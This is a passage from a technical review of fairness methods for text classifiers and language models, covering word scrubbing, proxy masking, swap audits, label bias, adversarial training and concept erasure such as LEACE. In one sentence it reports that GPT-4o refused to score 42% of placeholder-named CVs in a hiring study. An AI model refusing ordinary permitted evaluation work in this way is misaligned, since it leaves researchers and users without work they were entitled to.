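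With a pretrained RoBERTa, the pattern of false alarms across the 50 terms hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern. With random starting weights, the correlation was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Steed and colleagues think that RoBERTa had learned in pretraining that people often use "gay" as an insult. It labelled a text containing only that word as toxic. Removing the word from the fine-tuning data doesn't correct this association, because it also removes the harmless examples that could do so.

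In the toxicity task, the comments the model classified still contained identity terms, while in the biographies task the pronouns were missing from both the training and the test text. The toxicity result is therefore strong evidence against scrubbing only the training data, but weak evidence about a system that scrubs every document it processes.

### Masking proxies, and masking words at random

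Steed's co-author Panda went on to test whether scrubbing fails because pretrained models make good use of proxies. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, looked for words in the training data that tend to occur together with "he" or "she". They scored each word with normalised pointwise mutual information,

log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] / (−log P(x, y)),

where x is the word and y the group of pronouns. The score is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that "ballet" occurs in 1% of biographies, female pronouns in 46%, and both together in 0.8%. By chance, both would occur in 0.46%, so the score is log(0.8/0.46) divided by −log(0.008), or about 0.11.

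The researchers replaced every word above a threshold with a mask, the placeholder BERT learned to fill in during pretraining, and fine-tuned BERT on the masked text. They compared this with masking only the pronouns and with masking 30% of all words at random. The gap in the table is the root mean square across occupations, which gives larger gaps more weight.

| Training text | Accuracy | Root mean square gap | Correlation with share of women |
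|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 86.0% | 0.145 | 0.82 |
| Scrubbed | 85.9% | 0.103 | 0.72 |
| 30% of words masked at random | 85.4% | 0.110 | 0.74 |
| Proxies masked as well | 84.4% | 0.088 | 0.73 |

Scrubbing reduced the gap by 29%, random masking by 24% and proxy masking by 39%. Two concept erasure methods, which alter the representations instead of the text, reduced it to between 0.113 and 0.117. Proxy masking helped most in the occupations with the largest gaps. The gap fell from about 36 to 12 percentage points for the occupation "model" and from about 21 to 9.5 for "pastor".

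Panda and colleagues do not make entirely clear what text each run used. They write that they ran the experiments on biographies without names and pronouns, yet they list scrubbing as a separate treatment. The plain BERT run must have used text with pronouns, since scrubbing would otherwise have had almost nothing to remove.

If the random-masking run used text that still had its pronouns, BERT could nearly always tell the person's gender, because a biography with three pronouns would keep at least one of them 97% of the time. The gap still shrank by five-sixths as much as with scrubbing, so much of the benefit of scrubbing might come from making BERT rely less on any single word rather than from hiding gender. If the run used text that was already scrubbed, its result shows only that masking more words at random adds nothing to scrubbing. In either case, researchers who report that deleting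 certain words makes a classifier fairer should also test what happens when they delete words at random.

Targeting proxies reduced the gap by 0.022 more than random masking did, which is almost four times the reported spread of 0.006 between runs. But it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points compared with plain BERT. One reason is that proxies can also be evidence of the job. Words such as "software" and "computers" occur more often with "he", but they also identify a software engineer.

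The toxicity data gave a clearer result. Panda and colleagues tested BERT on template sentences that mentioned each of the 50 identity terms equally often. On average, it wrongly flagged 7.3% of the harmless sentences as toxic. The rate was 7.7% after either scrubbing or random masking, but 1.8% after masking the proxies. Since random masking did not help, the improvement clearly depended on which words were masked.

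Baksi and colleagues also deleted proxies from the biographies. They took the 75 common words in the biographies whose BERT vectors were closest to those of "he" and "she", and checked by hand that the words were related to gender. After they deleted these words, the pretrained model's bias fell in every occupation. They got similar results by deleting words whose vectors lay far enough along a gender direction like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues found. They did not delete 75 random words for comparison.

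### A case where scrubbing worked well

The most favourable result comes from a bachelor's thesis, *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment* (Petkova, 2025). It used a public dataset of 24,000 CVs, each with twelve structured features, a short biography and two suitability scores, one fair and one deliberately biased by gender. Petkova trained a model to predict the biased score without a gender field, then picked the 100 candidates with the highest predictions.

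The first model used the original biographies. For the second, Petkova scrubbed them, replacing words such as "fireman" and "mother" with "firefighter" and "parent", and then translated the text into French and back to remove traces of personal style.

| Measure | Original biographies | Scrubbed and translated |
|---|---|---|
| Women among the top 100 | 23% | 44% |
| Women among the top 10 | 10% | 50% |
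| Average error against the biased scores | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Average error against the fair scores | 0.050 | 0.049 |

The second model was worse at reproducing the biased scores, as desired. Withholding an attribute should help most in this situation, because the labels are biased and a model can reproduce the bias only by using gender. But the second model's average error against the fair scores was barely lower than the first's. Petkova tested scrubbing and translation only in combination, so either might account for most of the improvement. The same procedure did not significantly reduce ethnic bias, which Petkova attributes to the biographies containing little information about ethnicity.

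### Current language models

Recent language models still show gaps on the biographies. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 predict occupations on a reduced version of the dataset. The model was right 72.4% of the time, and its root mean square gap was 28.5 percentage points. This gap is about twice that of Panda and colleagues' plain BERT, although small samples in some occupations may have inflated it. The difference between women and men across all occupations was only about 6 points, so an overall comparison would hide most of the gap within occupations.

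*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* varied the first name in the biographies and found that the model recognised occupations more often when the name fit the job's gender stereotype. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 small open models on 30,000 of the biographies, but measured how much the predicted occupations of women and men differed. Even a perfect classifier would show a difference, because the women and men in the data have different jobs. None of these three tests compared scrubbed biographies with unscrubbed ones, so they don't show whether De-Arteaga and colleagues' improvement carries over to current models.

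Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested removing names at the point of decision rather than in training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn 60 anonymised American CVs into the standard Japanese format, then asked five language models to score each one out of 10 under male and female Japanese names. Female names scored about 0.16 points higher on average. An instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender made no meaningful difference.

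Replacing the names with a placeholder removed nearly all of the advantage, 0.135 of 0.139 points in the analysis of that condition. This was bound to happen because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Real CVs by women and men would differ in other ways too. The comparison excludes GPT-4o because it refused to score 42% of the CVs with the placeholder.

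## When demographic information in a representation biases a decision

To judge whether a model treats real applicants fairly, a researcher needs to know what score each applicant deserved, and hiring records rarely provide this. Isley and colleagues instead treated the real scores of their graduate applicants as correct, added a bias of known size, and measured how much of it a model learned.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) helps explain when a recoverable attribute matters by separating a feature's capacity to act as a proxy from a model's use of it. The paper compares four definitions of use. The loosest requires only that the proxy, or anything it causes, be among the model's inputs. Others require the output to change when the proxy does. Because some algorithms exploit any feature even weakly associated with the outcome, almost every feature may count as used, so the paper recommends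 that auditors start with the largest uses.

A model can also use an attribute without being unfair. In some areas of medicine, for example, a patient's demographic group helps predict risk, and using it may improve treatment.

### Where audit bias comes from

Most of the 1,112 applicants had a score between 10 and 17 on the officers' 4–20 scale. Isley and colleagues added a random amount averaging b points to each man's score and subtracted a random amount with the same average from each woman's. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, and b = 1 gives men an average advantage of 2 points. They then trained a linear model to predict the altered scores from the encoder's vectors, without giving it a gender field.

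Let Y be the correct score, B the added bias and R the representation. The best possible prediction of the altered score from R is the expected value of Y given R plus the expected value of B given R. Since B depends only on gender, the second part depends only on how likely the applicant is to be a man, judging by R. If that probability is π, the expected bias is

b × π − b × (1 − π) = 2bπ − b.

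The model thus adds more to a score the more the application looks like a man's. When an auditor swaps an application from female to male, the constant −b cancels out, which leaves

audit bias = audit bias with correct labels + label bias between the groups × average change in π.

In symbols,

bias(ν) = bias(μ) + (E[B | man] − E[B | woman]) × E[π(T(X, m)) − π(T(X, f))],

where ν is the model trained on biased labels, μ is the one trained on correct labels, and T(X, m) and T(X, f) are the male and female versions of an application. The last factor measures how strongly the representation encodes gender, and its maximum is 1.

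For OpenAI's encoder, the average change in π was 0.91. The audit bias with correct labels was −0.64, in women's favour. At b = 1, the audit bias is therefore

−0.64 + 2 × 1 × 0.91 = 1.18 points in men's favour.

The baseline is −0.64 ± 0.56, so the total could be from about 0.6 to 1.7. The two terms cancel at b = 0.35, so a model trained on slightly biased labels could pass an audit by accident.

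The label bias term is zero if the labels are fair or the swap doesn't change π, even if the representation encodes gender well. A probe's AUC is only a rough guide to the change in π. With a second, openly available encoder, the AUC for gender was 98.2%, only slightly below the 99.6% for OpenAI's, but the average change in π was 0.67 instead of 0.91. At b = 1, the label bias term would be 1.34 points instead of 1.82.

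The formula assumes that the label bias depends only on the gender in the application. Real prejudice may be more selective, for instance by penalising mothers more than other women. Isley and colleagues expect the same general pattern in such cases, but the sum would no longer be exact.

The bias changed who was admitted when each model selected the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions, about 222 people. As b rose, women's share of the admitted class fell steeply, reaching effectively zero at b = 2.5. The average correct score of the class also fell, because the model was replacing better-qualified women with less qualified men.

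### The same interaction in other data

Ceccon and colleagues found a similar interaction between label bias and proxies in five tabular and two medical image datasets, none of them text. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the training data but not in the test data. The table shows how many percentage points the disadvantaged group's true positive rate fell below the other group's. The proxy AUC is their measure of proxy strength.

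| Prediction task and attribute | Proxy AUC | Gap, no labels changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease, gender | 99.8% | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Violent crime rate, ethnicity | 98.5% | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Income, gender | 93.5% | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Credit risk, age | 79.4% | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 69.4% | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 68.2% | 5 | 5 | 9 |

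Changing the labels widened the gap most where the proxies were strong, and had no statistically significant effect in the bottom two rows. Ceccon and colleagues then removed, one by one, the features most correlated with the protected attribute from the income and employment data. The biased labels widened the gap less as they removed more of these proxies. This is good evidence for withholding proxies as well as the attribute when the labels are biased.

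A small gap can be misleading, though. In the employment data, the changed labels also lowered the true positive rate of the advantaged group. If a model can't distinguish the groups, biased labels worsen its predictions for both, so the gap stays small.

Adding more people from the disadvantaged group to the training data did not solve the problem either. When a fifth of the group's favourable labels were changed, leaving the group out of the training data produced a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

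### How a scrubbed model passes a swap audit

Isley and colleagues' scrubbing neutralises the explicit markers, which makes the male and female versions of an application identical. Any model gives identical inputs the same score, so its audit bias is exactly zero, even if its training labels were extremely biased.

But scrubbing doesn't remove the label bias from the predictions. The model still adds 2bπ − b to each score, with π now estimated from the scrubbed text. Suppose one applicant's scrubbed file mentions ballet and has a π of 0.3, while another's mentions rowing and has a π of 0.7. At b = 1, the model subtracts 0.4 from the first applicant's score and adds 0.4 to the second's. Swapping names and pronouns cannot reveal this, because it changes neither hobby. The researchers had told the language model that marked the gender signals not to mark interests and professions such as ballet,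 nursing and engineering, so neither the audit nor the scrubbing changed them.

The scrubbed applications still reveal a good deal about gender, so the model can still reproduce the bias. But the penalty no longer applies to all women equally. A woman with a typically male CV can gain from the biased labels, and a man with a typically female CV can lose out.

An auditor could avoid this problem by swapping more signals, but would then have to decide whether a man's version of a CV that mentions ballet should mention rowing instead. The alternative is to compare the scores of real women and men who are equally qualified, which requires correct labels.

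### When gender stands in for something missing

The baseline of −0.64 arose without any added label bias. Isley and colleagues prove that for a linear model

audit bias = sᵀ Var(R)⁻¹ Cov(R, Y),

where s is the average change that the swap causes in each number of the representation, and the rest is the set of weights that a regression learns for predicting the correct score Y. Correct labels therefore don't guarantee an audit bias of zero.

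The researchers suggest that the vectors missed public service, and a hypothetical example shows how this could bias a decision. Suppose officers give 2 extra points for public service, 60% of women and 28% of men have done it, and all applicants otherwise get 12 points. If the representation reveals gender but misses public service, the best prediction is 12 + 0.60 × 2 = 13.2 for every woman and 12 + 0.28 × 2 = 12.56 for every man. The audit bias is −0.64, although the officers treated everyone alike. A man who has done public service should get 14 points but gets 12.56, while a woman who has not should get 12 but gets 13.2.

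The numbers in this example are invented to match the baseline, but the study has some evidence for the explanation. When the researchers gave the model several hundred more facts about each applicant, including details of past academic performance, the bias against men almost disappeared. Deleting gender markers would have been the wrong remedy here, because the model would still lack those facts and might use weaker proxies instead.

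### Four remedies compared

Isley and colleagues tested four ways of keeping gender out of the model's decisions. Besides scrubbing, they tried:

- **Orthogonalization**, which adjusts the vectors so that none of their numbers correlates with gender.
- **Marginalization**, which scores both the male and the female version of every application and averages the two.
- **Rubrics**, which replace the encoder's vectors with scores on criteria that the admissions officers care about.

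| Method | Audit bias | Admitted class |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | Rises with label bias | Almost no women at the highest bias |
| Scrubbing | Zero by construction | Less balanced and weaker than with rubrics |
| Orthogonalization | Moderate | Weaker than with rubrics |
| Marginalization | Zero by construction | Many fewer women, and weaker, than with rubrics |
| Rubrics | Almost zero | Most balanced and strongest |

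Orthogonalization pushes decisions towards demographic parity. If a representation is fully independent of gender, women's share of the places must equal their share of the applicants. For example, if 60% of applicants were women and they would earn 70% of the places on merit, they would get only 60%. The researchers add that such balancing might itself be illegal.

Marginalization removes any score difference between the two versions of an application, even one caused by a missing feature. If a model gives the male version 13.00 points and the female version 13.64, both get 13.32. Women lose 0.32 points because the model penalised men, even though the officers had not. Marginalization still did better overall than scrubbing and orthogonalization.

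The rubric has 396 items, of which 335 come from transcripts, 39 from reference letters, 14 from essays and 8 from CVs. GPT-5 models extracted them from each application. The items predicted gender with an AUC of 61.7%, compared with 81.3% for the scrubbed text and 99.6% for the original. The class admitted with rubrics was the most balanced and had the highest correct scores at every level of added bias.

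Rubrics had an advantage in this test because the researchers built them from the officers' scoring guide and then judged them by the officers' scores. A second test, which used grades instead of officers' scores, supports the result. The researchers took students who had enrolled in 2024, added bias to their first-year grades in core quantitative courses, and had each model pick the top fifth. The rubric models picked students with higher real grades than the models that used the encoder's vectors did. However, the rubric models did not do better on every measure of prior grades and test scores.

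The rubric alone also predicted the correct scores better than the rubric and vectors combined, although the combination was better at predicting the biased scores. The vectors' extra information about gender had helped the model reproduce the bias, in line with the proof by Zanger-Tishler and others.

Rubrics cannot correct labels that give too much weight to a criterion everybody considers legitimate. In another experiment, Isley and colleagues raised the scores of applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of them men, and lowered everyone else's. Majors were among the rubric items, so the rubric model learned to overvalue these three. It still had almost no audit bias and admitted more women than the model that used the vectors, but the quality of its admitted class fell as the bias in the scores grew, and eventually dropped below that of the other model's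 class.

### How blindness can harm a group

All of these remedies try to stop gender from influencing the prediction, which some economics researchers argue is the wrong aim. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that blinding an algorithm to race "may do harm". They think a preference for fairness should affect only how people use predictions, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, and not how people estimate them. In their college admissions data, including race could increase both equity and efficiency.

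This could happen for the same reason as with the career gap that predicts poor performance only among men. Suppose students from one group rarely have access to test coaching, so those who score 600 do as well in college as others who score 640. A blind model underestimates them, and the college misses some of its best applicants.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, criticise a compromise in which a developer uses the protected attribute in training to equalise outcomes but keeps it out of the finished model. In their simulation, an employer hires on work experience alone, and women average 5 years of experience to men's 11. A model trained to hire women and men at similar rates, without seeing gender when it scores people, can only reach that goal through proxies. The simulated model favoured long hair, which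 is irrelevant to the job. It rejected some short-haired women whom the employer would have hired and accepted some long-haired men whom the employer would have rejected.

An employer who could use gender openly would set a lower threshold for women. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given hiring rate in each group, separate thresholds are at least as accurate as any blind rule. Thresholds select the people in each group who are most likely to succeed, and any other rule with the same rates has to replace some of them with people who are less likely to. If the other features reveal gender perfectly, a formally blind model can reconstruct it and apply separate thresholds, which is what the blindness rule was supposed to prevent. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that using such a model also changes people's incentives, and so could amplify the injustice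 it was meant to reduce.

One reply is that separate thresholds are hard to defend in court, because they use gender even more openly than a gender field would. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers debate whether treating groups differently in this technical sense is always illegal.

A second reply is that if a model's training labels come from decisions that undervalued women, giving it a gender field makes the bias easier to reproduce. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* that even biased data should be used for training if it contains some signal, and that the decision-maker's concern for equity should not change how the model is trained. Isley and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their model got worse at predicting the correct scores when they added the vectors to the rubric.

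Which side is right depends on whether anyone can correct the bias afterwards. In the admissions experiment this would be easy, because the researchers know its size, b. They could train a model with a gender field, subtract b from every man's prediction and add b to every woman's. An employer with ten years of hiring records does not know b. If the labels are trustworthy, or someone can estimate their bias, withholding protected attributes mostly discards useful information. Otherwise, it seems safer to restrict the model to criteria that experts can justify.

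### Whether less leakage means fairer predictions

Many methods for making text classifiers fairer try to remove the protected attribute from the representation, on the assumption that fairer predictions will follow. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested this assumption with eight training methods on two datasets. The first contains tweets labelled by sentiment (happy or sad) and dialect (African American or Standard American English). In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. The second is De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection of biographies.

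The table covers six of the methods. Fairness is 100 minus the root mean square gap in true positive rates, so higher is better. Probe accuracy is the share of people whose dialect or gender a small neural network could identify from the representation.

| Method | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: probe accuracy | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.2 | 87.9% | 85.1 | 98.0% |
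| Repeated linear removal | 85.6 | 86.7% | 88.6 | 97.6% |
| Training against a probe | 90.4 | 78.8% | 90.6 | 88.6% |
| Adjusting how often each group appears | 90.6 | 88.4% | 89.5 | 98.0% |
| Giving the model the attribute | 90.1 | 100% | 90.4 | 100% |
| Mixing the groups' vectors together | 88.1 | 54.2% | 84.3 | 76.3% |

Hiding the attribute was neither necessary nor sufficient for fairer predictions. The model that received the attribute as an input leaked it completely but was still among the fairest on both datasets. Its developers had balanced the training examples so that the attribute didn't help predict the answer. Adjusting how often each group appeared also made predictions fairer without hiding the attribute. Mixing the groups' vectors hid gender best on the biographies, but the predictions were slightly less fair than with ordinary training.

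Across the methods, the correlation between how well the representation hid the attribute and the fairness of the predictions was 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies. Shen and colleagues calculated these figures from 20,000 simulated points for each of five groups of methods, but based the simulations on only five runs per method, so the figures are less reliable than they appear. Most of the methods also left probe accuracy above 75%, so the study provides little evidence about representations that hide an attribute almost completely.

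Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) similarly conclude in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that stereotypical associations in language models can be independent of how fairly the models perform for different groups. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier built on it and every population it is applied to. For example, a college could transform its data so that this year's decisions are balanced, but lose that balance when next year's applicants are different.

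Shen and colleagues' results fit Isley and colleagues' formula well. Encoding an attribute causes little harm if the attribute doesn't help predict the training labels, as is the case after rebalancing. In the admissions experiment, the labels were biased, so gender did help predict them, and representations that encoded gender more strongly passed on more of the bias.

### Comparing reliance with the evidence

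If using a proxy can be justified, an auditor needs to know how much weight the evidence supports giving it. To test this, Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, described pairs of simulated patients to four language models and asked which patient should have priority. Some fields always helped to predict a patient's risk. Others were proxies, whose values depended partly on the patient's membership in a group that the prompt never mentioned, and the researchers controlled how well these proxies predicted risk.

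To measure how much a model relied on the proxies, they replaced one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group, left everything else unchanged, and recorded how much the probability of choosing that patient changed. They compared the result with that of a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 labelled examples in the language model's prompt.

The models relied on the proxies even when the proxies predicted nothing. In that case, the regression's average reliance was zero, while the models' ranged from 21 to 29 percentage points. This was partly because the models treated higher values as a sign of greater need. When Wu and Xiao replaced the numbers with ordered labels ("level 1" to "level 4") or arbitrary two-letter codes for the same four categories, reliance usually fell, and it was lowest with the codes.

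| Model | Numbers | Ordered labels | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

The table gives reliance on the proxies in percentage points when they predict nothing, so every value should be zero. The difference between ordered labels and codes was statistically clear for every model except DeepSeek's. Income bands and credit tiers are also ordered and often correlate with group membership, so a model could disadvantage a group through them without identifying anyone's group.

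When the researchers made the proxies informative, the models hardly adjusted. For each one-point rise in the regression's reliance, the reliance of three of the models rose by 0.05 points on average. DeepSeek's model changed its choice by 24 points when the proxies were useless and by 21 points when the regression supported a change of 23. An audit that recorded only the size of the change would give similar results for the two cases, although the reliance was unwarranted in the first and about right in the second.

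Claude's reliance on the proxies also depended on their names. Without examples in the prompt, using names like "community health index" instead of biomarker names cut reliance by 20.7 points, to about −1. With 80 examples, reliance rose back to 18.6 points. A developer who tested only the prompt without examples might conclude that the model ignores social proxies. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem either. In two conditions, Claude misranked patients at similar rates (27.3% and 25.8%), but its reliance was 10.1 points in one and −8.1 in the other.

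In the only test on real records, Claude chose which of two discharged American diabetes patients to call first. Insurance type and admission source are categories with no natural order, and replacing them with values typical of the other racial group changed its choices by just 0.2 points, close to the regression's 1.3. But when Wu and Xiao changed a patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and made that change predictive enough to justify a shift of 10.4 points, Claude's choices shifted by 40.3.

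Most of these results come from invented patients and simple linear rules, and the researchers didn't test whether doctors make the same mistakes with the same displays. The models also learned about the task from the prompt, so a classifier trained on thousands of records might follow the evidence more closely.

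## Removing an attribute by using its labels

Unlike withholding, methods that deliberately remove a protected attribute need labels for it. To remove gender from a representation, a developer first has to find out the gender of the people in the training data, then give those labels to a procedure that locates gender in the vectors and deletes it. A US lender that is not allowed to collect race or sex therefore can't use most of these methods, although *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) tests a version that uses people's profile texts instead of labels.

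Adversarial training removes the attribute while the encoder is still learning. Concept erasure leaves the encoder alone and alters its vectors afterwards.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training uses three networks. The encoder h turns a text x into a vector, the classifier c predicts the task label y from that vector, and the adversary adv predicts the protected attribute z from the same vector. Each round of training has four steps:

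1. The encoder computes vectors for a batch of texts.
2. The classifier predicts the task labels and the adversary predicts the attributes.
3. The training program adjusts the adversary to reduce the adversary's errors, and the classifier to reduce the classifier's errors.
4. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the classifier's errors and increase the adversary's.

If L is the loss, a number that grows with the size of the errors, the adversary minimises

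L(adv(h(x)), z),

while the encoder and classifier minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z).

The constant λ sets how much hiding the attribute counts relative to doing the task well.

Developers usually implement the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the vector forward unchanged. During the backward pass, which computes how each number in the vector should change, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ. Suppose that raising one number in a woman's vector by 0.1 would reduce the adversary's loss by 0.04. Without the reversal, training would adjust the encoder to raise that number, which makes gender easier to predict. With the reversal, training adjusts the encoder to lower it. The adversary still trains on the unreversed gradient, so it keeps improving as the encoder changes.

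Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, used adversarial training to try to remove the reviewer's age group, sex and country from representations of reviews on the website Trustpilot. Their main network predicted the star rating, and adversaries predicted the three attributes.

| | Age | Sex | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common group | 57.8% | 62.3% | 20.0% |
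| Adversary's accuracy, ordinary training | 65.3% | 66.9% | 53.4% |
| Adversary's accuracy, training against all three | 61.8% | 62.5% | 28.1% |

Information about users' sex appeared to vanish and information about their country nearly did, while the F1 score on the main task barely changed, from 40.1% to 40.2%. In a second experiment, on labelling parts of speech, adversarial training raised average accuracy on texts in African American vernacular from 71.7% to 77.0%, although the training data contained no such texts. Li and colleagues concluded that their representations hid much of the users' personal information, but they based this on the accuracy of the adversaries that the encoder had trained against. They did not train a separate probe on the finished vectors.

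### What a fresh probe recovered

Elazar and Goldberg added an adversary to their sentiment encoder to remove information about race. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about chance, stayed there, and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary. The probe predicted race correctly 56.0% of the time on the same tweets and 59.7% of the time on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

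| Attribute and main task | Probe, ordinary training | Probe, adversarial training | Main task, ordinary | Main task, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Race, mention | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Gender, mention | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Age, mention | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage of race in the sentiment task, measured from the 50% baseline, but only about a sixth of the leakage of gender in the mention task.

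A likely reason is that the encoder only has to fool the adversary in its current state. It can do that by moving the information about race to a part of the vector that the adversary has not yet learned to use, then moving it again as the adversary catches up. Once the encoder is frozen, the information stays in place, so a new probe can be trained for as long as it takes to find it.

Elazar and Goldberg also ruled out the explanation that the encoder had removed demographic information from its representations of the training data but failed to generalise. Probes tested on a held-out tenth of that data did even better, with up to 64.3% for race. The tweets for which at least nine of ten probes got race right contained rarer words than the tweets on which the probes disagreed. Training adjusts a rare word's vector only a few times, so the vector may keep an association with one group. This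 accounts for only a small part of the leakage, though. A probe scored 59.3% when they combined the word vectors of a leaky encoder with the rest of a well-guarded one, and 67.8% when they combined the well-guarded encoder's word vectors with the rest of the leaky one.

Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. Five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy for race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten adversaries, or with λ as high as 5, the model could no longer learn the main task. No setting worked best for every attribute. On the unbalanced data, five adversaries cut the probe's accuracy from 73.5% to 58.6% and the sentiment accuracy from 79.5% to 71.5%. Barrett and colleagues later found that, after adversarial training, gender and age could be predicted only at close to chance on most new samples, but they did not retest race.

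### Projecting the attribute out

Concept erasure avoids the moving target because the vectors have stopped changing. In the simplest version, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted from the vector of every gender-neutral word its component along their gender direction g, so that "nurse" no longer leaned towards "she" or "he".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that subtracting a gender direction from word embeddings hides the bias more than it removes it. Words that had leaned towards "she" before the subtraction still clustered together afterwards, as did words that had leaned towards "he". Removing one direction leaves the other similarities between words in place. "Softball" and "bookkeeper", for example, keep most of their similarity, so a classifier can still learn which neighbourhoods of words are stereotypically female.

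Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded with iterative nullspace projection, which uses the labels to find the directions instead of relying on a researcher's choice of word pairs. For an attribute with two groups, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors, and call its weights w.
2. Replace each vector x with x − (w·x / w·w) w. The new vector has a dot product of zero with w, so the classifier gives everybody the same answer.
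3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

The researchers applied the procedure to 7,500 strongly male-leaning words, 7,500 strongly female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral words. Beforehand, a linear classifier separated the male-leaning words from the female-leaning words perfectly, which is unsurprising because they had labelled the words by their position along the line from "he" to "she". After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still got 85.0%.

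Thirty-five rounds may be far more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the average male and average female vectors, protects about as well against linear classifiers and changes the words' nearest neighbours less.

R-LACE, which Ravfogel and others proposed in 2022, trains two components against each other, as adversarial training does. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes them as a linear predictor trained to recover the attribute and a linear transformation adjusted to prevent this, with a limit on how many directions the transformation can remove. R-LACE keeps the encoder fixed and allows only a linear predictor, so its optimization is much easier to solve than that of adversarial training.

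### LEACE and equal averages

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes the need for the search. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict an attribute better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. "Better" here means a lower convex loss, the kind of loss developers normally use to train linear classifiers.

One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, the classifier therefore gives both groups the same average score. Individual scores can still vary around that average, but under a convex loss this variation never lowers the expected loss, so no linear classifier can do better than one that gives everyone the same score.

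The formula that makes the averages equal is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X]).

Here E[X] is the average vector of everybody, W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that is correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, and provided the covariance matrix Σ of the vectors has an inverse, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

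where δ is the women's average minus the men's and μ is the overall average. The fraction in brackets measures how far a person's vector lies towards the women's side. If half of the people are women, their average is μ + ½δ. The fraction for that vector is ½, so the formula subtracts ½δ and leaves μ. The men's average, μ − ½δ, also ends up at μ. Of all the linear transformations that equalise the averages, this one changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance.

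The guarantee is exact only for the people whose vectors the developer used to calculate δ and Σ. For new applicants the averages will differ slightly, and the difference will be smaller if the developer used vectors from many people relative to the length of each vector.

A more serious limitation is that vectors can fully reveal a person's group even when the groups have equal averages. Suppose each person's vector has just two numbers. Half of the women have (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1), while half of the men have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so δ is zero and LEACE leaves every vector unchanged. A linear probe trained in the usual way gives everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. But a probe that can multiply the two numbers gets +1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so it can classify everyone correctly.

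A linear probe set by hand can still be right for three of the four types of vector, by classifying a person as a woman if the two numbers add up to more than 1. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns the training loss, not the number of correct answers.

This also explains why iterative nullspace projection brought a linear classifier to 49.3% but left a neural network at 85.0%. Linear erasure may be sufficient if the developer's decision model is a linear layer on top of the erased vectors, but not if it is a neural network with hidden layers or if outsiders get hold of the vectors.

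### The limit set by the task

If β is the gap between the groups' shares of positive labels, a probe can reach an AUC of ½ + |β|/2 from the task label alone. That AUC also limits what a perfect erasure method can achieve.

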